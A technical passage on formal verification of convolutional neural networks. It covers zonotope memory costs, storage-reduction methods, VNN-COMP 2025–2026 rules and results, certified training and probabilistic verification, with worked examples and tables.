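For a 224 × 224 colour image, the zonotope has 150,528 generators, and VGG16's first layer has 3,211,264 neurons. Storing the zonotope at that layer takes 1.9 TB, before any ReLU adds generators. Each generator takes up 12.8 MB, so a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold fewer than 1,900 of them.

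### Ways to store less

The simplest remedy is to let fewer pixels vary. A single pixel needs three generators, one for each colour value, which take up 39 MB at VGG16's first layer, but the proof then covers changes to that pixel only. The ImageStar experiments on VGG networks used only one generator.

A related remedy is to describe the images by a few underlying quantities. In the cGAN benchmark of the annual verification competition, the first part of the network produces a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The second part estimates the distance from the image. The input set needs five generators, but the proof doesn't cover images that the first part cannot produce.

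Storing only nonzero entries loses no precision. The table shows the memory needed for VGG16 when all 150,528 input values vary, counting four bytes for each stored value and four for its position. These figures leave out the generators that ReLUs add.

| Convolution layer | Most nonzero entries per generator | All entries stored | Nonzero entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 576 | 1.9 TB | 0.7 GB |
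| Second | 1,600 | 1.9 TB | 1.9 GB |
| Last in the third block | 25,600 | 483 GB | 31 GB |
| Last in the network | 86,528 | 60 GB | 104 GB |

In the last row, the sparse format needs more memory than the full one because nearly every entry is nonzero, and the sparse format stores the position of each nonzero entry as well as its value.

A verifier can also merge small generators into a box. It keeps a set $J$ of generators and replaces the others with one image of radii:

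$$r = \sum_{j \notin J} |g_j| .$$

This is sound, because the removed generators can never move a neuron by more than its radius. The price is precision. After the toy network's first ReLU, with DeepZ's relaxation, suppose we keep only the generator of $x_3$, which is (−0.05, 0, 0.1, 0). The rest becomes a box with radii (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.15). If the second convolution treats this box as a radius image, the two scores receive independent errors of up to 0.3 each, and

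$$z_1 - z_2 \in [-1.3,\ 0.2],$$

which is too wide for the proof. If every side of the box first becomes a generator of its own, $r_2$ cancels again and the range is [−0.9, −0.2]. But this takes one generator per neuron, so in a large layer it saves memory only while those generators remain sparse.

Backward bounds replace the set with a few linear expressions. Comparing the correct class with the 999 others in ImageNet takes 999 expressions, which need 12.8 GB at VGG16's first layer. The main drawback is the time needed for separate passes for the hidden neurons. The method also bounds only the chosen comparisons and does not describe the whole output set.

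### How the competition counts

The verification competition gives the best overview of what current tools can do. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, most of which have a 24 GB graphics card. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues explain that if tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A "holds" answer therefore counts as correct unless someone refutes it. In 2026 the organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples. The input has to meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but its answer cannot be used to penalise a tool that returned "holds".

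The VNN-COMP ranking was fairly stable from 2025 to 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN first, PyRAT third, CORA fourth and NNV fifth out of seven tools. In 2026, with 13 tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV kept their places and CORA came sixth. PyRAT and CORA propagate zonotopes, and NNV propagates star sets.

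### Results on convolutional networks

The 2026 benchmarks with convolutions include the following. "Certified training" means training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Input values | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1, with max pooling | 138 million | 150,528 | One pixel up to all pixels |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Radius not stated |
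| TinyImageNet | 1 residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Radius not stated |
| Certified training | 6 | Not stated | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images | Radius 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 |
| MetaRoom | 100, with 4 or 6 layers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025° |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 3 | 0.1 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | Not stated |
| Collins (aircraft parts) | 3 | 0.06 to 0.26 million | 400 to 800 | For robustness, 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40% |

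Both competition reports refer to the 2022 edition for details on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Neither report gives the amount a pixel may change in the VGG16 problems, which makes those results hard to compare with others.

The next table gives the number of properties each tool reported to hold, followed by the number it refuted. A dash means the tool entered the benchmark but has no result there. Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every problem.

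| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 18 | 18, 0 | 15, 0 | – | Not entered |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127, 33 | 88, 31 | 93, 12 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139, 38 | 75, 35 | 80, 10 | – |
| Certified training | 60 | 27, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 3 | – |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 93, 6 | 93, 5 | 92, 4 | 90, 0 |
| MalBeWare | 150 | 121, 29 | 118, 28 | 119, 17 | 116, 10 |
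| Collins | 62 | 45, 17 | 45, 17 | 45, 17 | 45, 0 |

So a network with 138 million parameters can be verified, at least for these 18 properties and with an average limit of 20 minutes each. Zonotopes can also work at this size, since PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties with them. Its developers mention several kinds of zonotope and fast computation on graphics processors, but do not explain how it avoids the 1.9 TB. The two ImageStar tools, NNV and nnenum, entered this benchmark but have no result.

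NNV's 93 and 80 results for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are probably not all proofs. The approximate ImageStar scheme proved nothing on the smaller OVAL21 networks, and NNV's developers don't say on which benchmarks they used the probabilistic mode described earlier. The Collins row fits poorly with the 47 refutations they reported for 62 problems of this kind, unless those were different problems.

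Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in 2026. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It combines zonotopes, star sets and optimised linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. It reported that 16 of the VGG16 properties hold, and it received no penalty on any benchmark.

### Parameters and difficulty

Most of VGG16's parameters are outside its convolution layers. The first fully connected layer has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, or 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters. A perturbation of the input can often change only a small share of the neurons. By the widening rule for generators, one pixel can influence at most about 410,000 of the 13.5 million ReLUs in the convolution layers, or 3%. The rest stay fixed, and many of the 410,000 will change too little to switch between active and inactive.

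MetaRoom's networks are also large, with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the input set is small because the camera barely moves. Each of the four tools in the table reported that at least 90 of the 100 properties hold. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which have fewer than 2 million parameters. These networks replace most values with their sign, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems.

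The largest input in the competition, with 1.2 million values, appears in an object detection benchmark from Collins Aerospace. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both solved all six of its problems, but only by finding counterexamples, which takes far less memory than a proof.

Networks with few inputs can also be hard to verify. The cGAN networks have five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each proved eight of the 21 properties, while CORA and NNV proved none.

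A benchmark called ReluSplitter isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. We can do this to $r_2$ in the toy network, whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.8:

$$r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2 - 0.6) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6 - y_2) + 0.6 .$$

Both new ReLUs can be active or inactive, depending on the input. DeepZ's relaxation now gives $r_2$ the range [0.3, 0.9], although the network is only slightly larger and computes exactly the same scores.

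Results from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting any ReLUs. On the 120 ReluSplitter problems, which include the original networks, it reported that 28 properties hold, compared with 96 for α,β-CROWN. It proved no properties on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. On MalBeWare it solved all but one of the 150 problems, so that benchmark is no longer much of a test for the best tools.

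That last result is partly by design. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They also used CROWN while training the networks. α,β-CROWN's 80% on CIFAR-100 is therefore the share of difficult problems it solved on networks trained for verification. It does not measure how many ordinary images are provably robust.

### Training, width and radius

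The certified training benchmark comes with more informative figures. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, a method that combines attacks on the training images with interval bounds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Undecided |
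|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The CIFAR-10 networks for the larger radius leave far fewer images undecided because each network was trained for its own radius. At 8/255, the training has to make the network much easier to bound, which lowers its accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

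At 2/255, the verifier leaves more than twice as many images undecided for the wide network as for the standard one. It also proves fewer properties for the wide network, but that network may not be less robust. If every undecided property held, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The verifier's time limit, rather than the networks themselves, may therefore determine which one looks better.

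For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, including three on which verification had timed out in his own tests. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems, with time limits that averaged six minutes.

### Zonotopes on graphics processors

CORA now processes many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor. This suits methods that split a problem into parts, because all the parts go through the same layers. Memory limits how many parts can be processed at once. A CIFAR-10 set takes 403 MB at the layer with 32 filters, so 24 GB would hold 59 of them, not counting any ReLU generators or working space.

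CORA also uses the output set to narrow down the input set. According to the descriptions in both competition reports, it repeatedly encloses the inputs that could still be unsafe. The idea is easy to follow on the toy network. Suppose we want to prove that the middle score never leads the first by more than 0.85. The true maximum is 0.8, but DeepZ's relaxation allows 0.9, so the first attempt fails. An unsafe input would have to satisfy

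$$-0.55 + 0.05\alpha_1 - 0.15\alpha_3 + 0.1\alpha_5 + 0.05\nu \;<\; -0.85 .$$

Even if all the other factors take their most helpful values, this requires $\alpha_1 < 0$, $\alpha_3 > \tfrac23$ and $\alpha_5 < -\tfrac12$. So $x_1$ is below 0.8 and $x_3$ is above 0.866. On this smaller set, $y_1 = x_1 - x_3$ is negative and $r_1$ is 0. The lead is then $r_3 = x_3 - x_5$, which is at most 0.8, and the proof succeeds without splitting.

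This works because the output's generators still carry the factors of the input pixels. Merging those generators into a box is one way to save memory, but it interferes with the refinement because the verifier can no longer trace the unsafe outputs back to particular pixels.

CORA did nearly as well as the other tools at proving properties of the convolutional networks in MetaRoom, MalBeWare and Collins, but it has no result for the residual networks or the certified training benchmark. The competition report does not give the reason.

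### Training with sets

Koller, Ladner and Althoff's set-based training (2025) propagates zonotopes through the network during training, whereas most certified training uses intervals. Zonotopes should bound the outputs more tightly, but they need far more memory. For a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, intervals take up 34 MB at the convolutional layer with 32 filters, while zonotopes with one generator per input value take up 52 GB. For the same batch, zonotopes need only 0.4 GB at a fully connected layer with 250 neurons. Training usually has to keep every layer's values until it has computed the gradients, so the memory adds up across layers.

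The competition includes networks from set-based training, but they are fully connected, with layers of 250 neurons. Their benchmark also includes networks from ordinary and interval training. α,β-CROWN solved 152 of its 180 problems and CORA solved 140. Most of these were refutations (127 of α,β-CROWN's 152), and the published totals do not separate the three kinds of training. We therefore cannot tell from them whether set-based training helps, or whether it would help with a large convolutional network. Using it on such a network would require limiting the number of generators, for example by letting only some directions vary at a time.

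### Networks that label every pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel, such as road, car or pavement. To prove that no label changes, a verifier must compare the correct class with every other class at every pixel. This takes 953,344 comparisons for a 224 × 224 image with 20 classes, whereas verifying a CIFAR-10 classifier on one image takes nine.

This removes one advantage of backward bounds, which need an expression for each comparison. A forward method computes one output set and derives all the comparisons from it. It can also report which labels are certain, which is more useful than a single "unknown" for the whole image. But the output set is large because each generator now holds about a million numbers.

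NNV supports segmentation networks. In the competition, it starts with a loose approximation that comes from 2021 work on these networks. The competition has no segmentation benchmark. The closest benchmark is a small version of the object detector YOLO, which takes a 52 × 52 image and proposes 845 boxes. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the object. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties and PyRAT proved 50, while NNV has no result.

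### Probabilities in place of proofs

NNV's probabilistic mode scales further because it only has to run the network, without bounding its layers. In its simplest form, such a method first fixes the shape of an output set. It then runs the network on $n$ random inputs and enlarges the set until it contains all $n$ outputs. The probability that the set still misses more than a share $\delta$ of the inputs is at most

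$$(1 - \delta)^n .$$

For $\delta = 0.001$ and a probability of 0.001, this gives $n = 6905$. The value of $n$ doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of pixels. Conformal prediction, which NNV uses, relies on similar reasoning but can also leave some of the sampled outputs outside the set.

The guarantee concerns random noise, and attacks are not random. Take a score that is a sum of 3,072 pixel values, each with the weight $a$ and a perturbation radius of $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the score changes by $3072\,a\varepsilon$. If the pixels vary independently and uniformly, the standard deviation is

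$$a\varepsilon \sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,a\varepsilon ,$$

so the worst case is 96 standard deviations away. The largest change among 6,905 samples is usually about four. The resulting set would satisfy the guarantee and still cover only about 4% of the true range. For sensor noise this may be exactly the right question. It is the wrong one for robustness against an attacker.

The cGAN results show how sampling can fail. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and returns "holds" if it finds nothing unsafe. Its developer calls these answers unsound. SobolBox answered all 21 problems but missed two of the 12 violations, for which it was penalised. No other tool refuted the nine other properties it reported to hold, so it earned points for them, although α,β-CROWN could prove only eight.

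Tools that aim for soundness can also give wrong answers. SoundnessBench contains convolutional networks with counterexamples that are hard to find. In 2026 the organisers penalised one of α,β-CROWN's 60 answers on this benchmark and eight of NeuralSAT's.

### A smaller matrix or a faster convolution

If memory is sufficient and speed is the only aim, a verifier can either merge most of the neurons and work with the irregular matrix that remains, or keep the whole convolution and use fast GPU routines.

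Counting multiplications gives a first estimate. Let a layer take $n$ channels of $r \times r$ values to $n$ channels of the same size, with filters of size $k \times k$. Sliding the filters over one generator takes about $r^2 n^2 k^2$ multiplications. If the verifier keeps a share $q$ of the neurons before and after the layer, the reduced matrix has $(q\,r^2 n)^2$ entries, zeros included. It needs fewer multiplications than the convolution when

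$$q < \frac{k}{r} .$$

The limit does not depend on the number of channels. For 3 × 3 filters, it is 38% for an 8 × 8 layer, 9.4% for a 32 × 32 layer and 1.3% for a 224 × 224 layer. Zhang and Xu kept at most 8% of the neurons in each convolution layer of their CIFAR-10 network. At that level, a verifier might store the reduced matrix with all its zeros, which suits graphics processors better than a sparse list. Skipping the zeros would require even fewer multiplications, but each would take longer.

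The reduction also shortens every generator. With 10% of the neurons left, the CIFAR-10 set takes 40 MB instead of 403 MB. Some of this saving is lost because Ladner and Althoff add an interval to a zonotope by appending one generator for each neuron with an interval bias.

The full convolution suits batch verification better than network reduction does, because a graphics processor is most efficient when many sets pass through the same weights, and reduction gives each image a different network.

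The reduction experiments described earlier do not answer this question. Ladner and Althoff used an ordinary processor, and Zhang and Xu reported no run without the reduction. The REDNet experiments come closest to answering it, but REDNet removes only stable neurons, so its results provide little evidence about merging.

A direct test would run one verifier on the same images, with the same relaxation and graphics card, in three versions: the full convolution, the reduced matrix with its zeros, and the reduced matrix without them. It would have to count the proofs, because a reduction that fails quickly is not an improvement. The measured time would have to include building the reduced network and failed attempts. Recording peak memory and the number of unstable ReLUs would show where any gain came from. The test would also need images of several sizes, since the break-even point depends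 on $k/r$. MetaRoom would be a reasonable start, because CORA, the toolbox that Ladner and Althoff used for merging, already proves 90 of its 100 properties.
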